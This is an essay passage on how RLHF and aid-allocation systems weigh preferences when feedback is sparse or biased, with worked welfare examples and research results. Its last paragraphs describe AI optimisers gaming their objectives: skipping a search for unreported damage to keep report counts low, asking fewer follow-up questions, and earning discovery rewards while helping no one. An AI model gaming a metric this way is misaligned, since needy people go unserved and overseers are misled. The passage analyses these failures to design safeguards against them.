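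Even complete feedback would not settle whose preferences should count. Suppose 70% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. B is better on average (0.65 against 0.42), but A wins 70% of comparisons if everyone chooses the answer they prefer.

People's inconsistency helps a little, because they choose almost at random between answers they value nearly equally. In a common model, the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value)), where a higher β means more consistent choices. With β at 5, the majority picks A only 62% of the time and B wins overall, but with β at 20, A wins again.

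*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that this loss of information is unavoidable. RLHF fits a single "mythical user" to everyone's choices. If each person makes one comparison and β is 5, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average welfare. Standard RLHF can do much worse, especially since developers usually require the trained model to stay close to the original. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns of "minority erasure", in which averaging removes rare but important preferences.

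Newer methods try to protect particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, serve different answers to different users and give a guarantee for every listed group, even if the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, their method gave the worst-served group about 93% of the welfare of its best single choice, compared with 78% for a method that ignored groups. The error in the guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled from a group. A group that makes up 1% of users therefore has about ten times the error for the whole population, and a group that supplies no feedback has no guarantee.

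*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) corrects biased participation by selecting or reweighting the people who give feedback. Reweighting still needs feedback from someone in each group. It also assumes that people's answers reflect their real preferences, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that they often don't.

The experiments therefore establish that training on reactions changes a chatbot to suit whatever earns reactions, sometimes at the expense of its other qualities. It is an inference that people who never react get worse answers as a result, because none of these studies compared answer quality for users who react and users who don't, or measured what non-users would want. Silent users share in any general improvement, since a good answer to one person, unlike a cash grant, takes nothing from another. They lose when users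 with conflicting tastes share a single model, as with unwanted goodbyes.

We also can't assume that the resulting bias favours the privileged. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that the reward models it examined agreed most with the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education.

### Rules for setting the objective, and what they cost

An agency should first write down its goal separately from the signal it tracks. In the two-group example, the goal is total welfare and the signal is recorded benefit. Writing down the goal doesn't by itself change who gets aid, but it gives people something to test the signal against. The drawback is that nobody can compute the goal daily, so managers are harder to hold to account. If the agency also learns the recording rate, it can correct for it. An error in the estimated rate matters less than ignoring the gap in recording.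 If the agency thought the rate was 10% when it was really 25%, it would give group 2 too much (86 units), but true welfare would be 13.00, still above the 12.13 from trusting the records.

If the agency doesn't know the rate, it should treat missing data as uncertain rather than as zero. Suppose it thinks the records are equally likely to capture a quarter of group 2's benefit or all of it. In the second case, group 2 benefits only a quarter as much from the same aid. Maximising expected welfare then gives group 2 about 28 units. Setting a minimum allocation of 30 has a similar effect without requiring the agency to estimate probabilities. The last column of the table shows the loss from each policy if the records turned out to be complete.

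| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | True welfare if records miss three-quarters | Loss if records are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the records | 94 | 6 | 12.13 | none |
| Allow for uncertainty | 72 | 28 | 13.78 | 5% |
| Reserve 30 for group 2 | 70 | 30 | 13.84 | 6% |
| Assume a quarter is recorded | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | 14% |

A minimum allocation also tends to become a maximum. Software that maximises the recorded total will give group 2 exactly 30 units, however strong the evidence of need, unless someone also changes the objective.

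Reporting coverage beside performance would make the problem visible. At an allocation of 94 and 6, the dashboard would show a recorded benefit of 9.70 for group 1 with full coverage, and 0.61 for group 2 with 25% coverage. A manager could divide 0.61 by 0.25 to correct group 2's benefit and find that total true welfare had fallen to 12.13. Coverage figures require outside surveys, and they help only if somebody acts on them. Stating what the data omit takes less work. OpenAI does this with its usage figures to September 2026, noting that they exclude business accounts and its coding product and so probably underrepresent business and technical use.

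An agency with the even-chance beliefs above could afford to spend up to about 7 of its 100 units on a survey that revealed the true recording rate, because the better split would make up for the smaller budget. The survey would also delay help, which may be unacceptable after a disaster. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) makes a similar case for chatbots, whose developers often collect preferences opportunistically. It recommends choosing questions whose answers would reduce the model's uncertainty.

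Designers can also test a system by simulating a group with few records. They take two groups with complete records, confirm that the system treats both properly, then delete most of one group's records and run it again. If that group's share of the help falls from 50 percent to 6 percent, the system has failed the test.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) ran a test of this kind on labelled chatbot answers, hiding ratings so that bad answers were up to 30 times as likely as good ones to have a rating. A simple average of the remaining ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they gave it approximate response rates from outside the ratings. Without those rates, the corrections were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. The test requires little beyond staff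 time. Its weakness is that designers can simulate only the kinds of missing data they think of, and the people whose data they hide are otherwise just like those in the data.

### Would a more capable AI solve the problem?

A better optimiser maximising the same recorded total would only reach 94 and 6 faster. But a more capable system could help by inferring need from faint evidence or by asking people directly.

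Inference has limits that better software cannot remove. The results of Gölz and colleagues apply to every method that uses the same comparisons, and the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues describe remains even with unlimited data. AI judges also seem to miss things only users know. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared a model's revisions with and without users' feedback. Revisions made with feedback fixed the users' problems significantly more often, yet AI judges often preferred the revisions made without it.

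Systems can collect more data from each user without asking. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tested two language models on 695 pairs of answers, and the models correctly predicted which answer a person preferred only 53% and 55% of the time. Training on mouse movements improved these predictions considerably. But this adds data only about people who already use the system, so it could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

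Asking people is more promising, and AI could make it much cheaper. An interview programme that is too expensive at 10 units is worthwhile at 2. Whether the software would fund interviews depends on what its objective counts. Suppose spending 5 units on outreach would let the agency record all of group 2's benefit. Software that maximises recorded benefit and controls the outreach budget would spend those 5 units. Splitting the other 95 evenly between the two groups would then raise both recorded benefit and true welfare to 13.78, from 10.31 and 12.13 respectively.

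A city repair service, however, might tell its software to keep the number of open reports as low as possible. In the storm example, Districts A and B have a total of 520 reports. A door-to-door search that found the other 800 damaged homes in District A would raise the total to 1,320, so the software would score better without the search. Meta's experiment is a small real example of an objective that discourages asking. The versions of its chatbot trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

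Designers could reward the discovery of unrecorded need, but finding need is only a means to meeting it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for an intermediate step can cause severe failure. Suppose a system earns 1 point for each household it finds and 20 for each one it helps. If finding a household takes a day and helping one takes a month, the system earns 30 points a month by searching and only 20 by helping, so it will compile a list of people in need and help none of them. A safer rule gives credit only after an inspector visits a random sample of homes and confirms that each household needed help and received it. The agency would have to pay for those visits however capable the software became, and choose the homes from a list that doesn't depend on the software's records.
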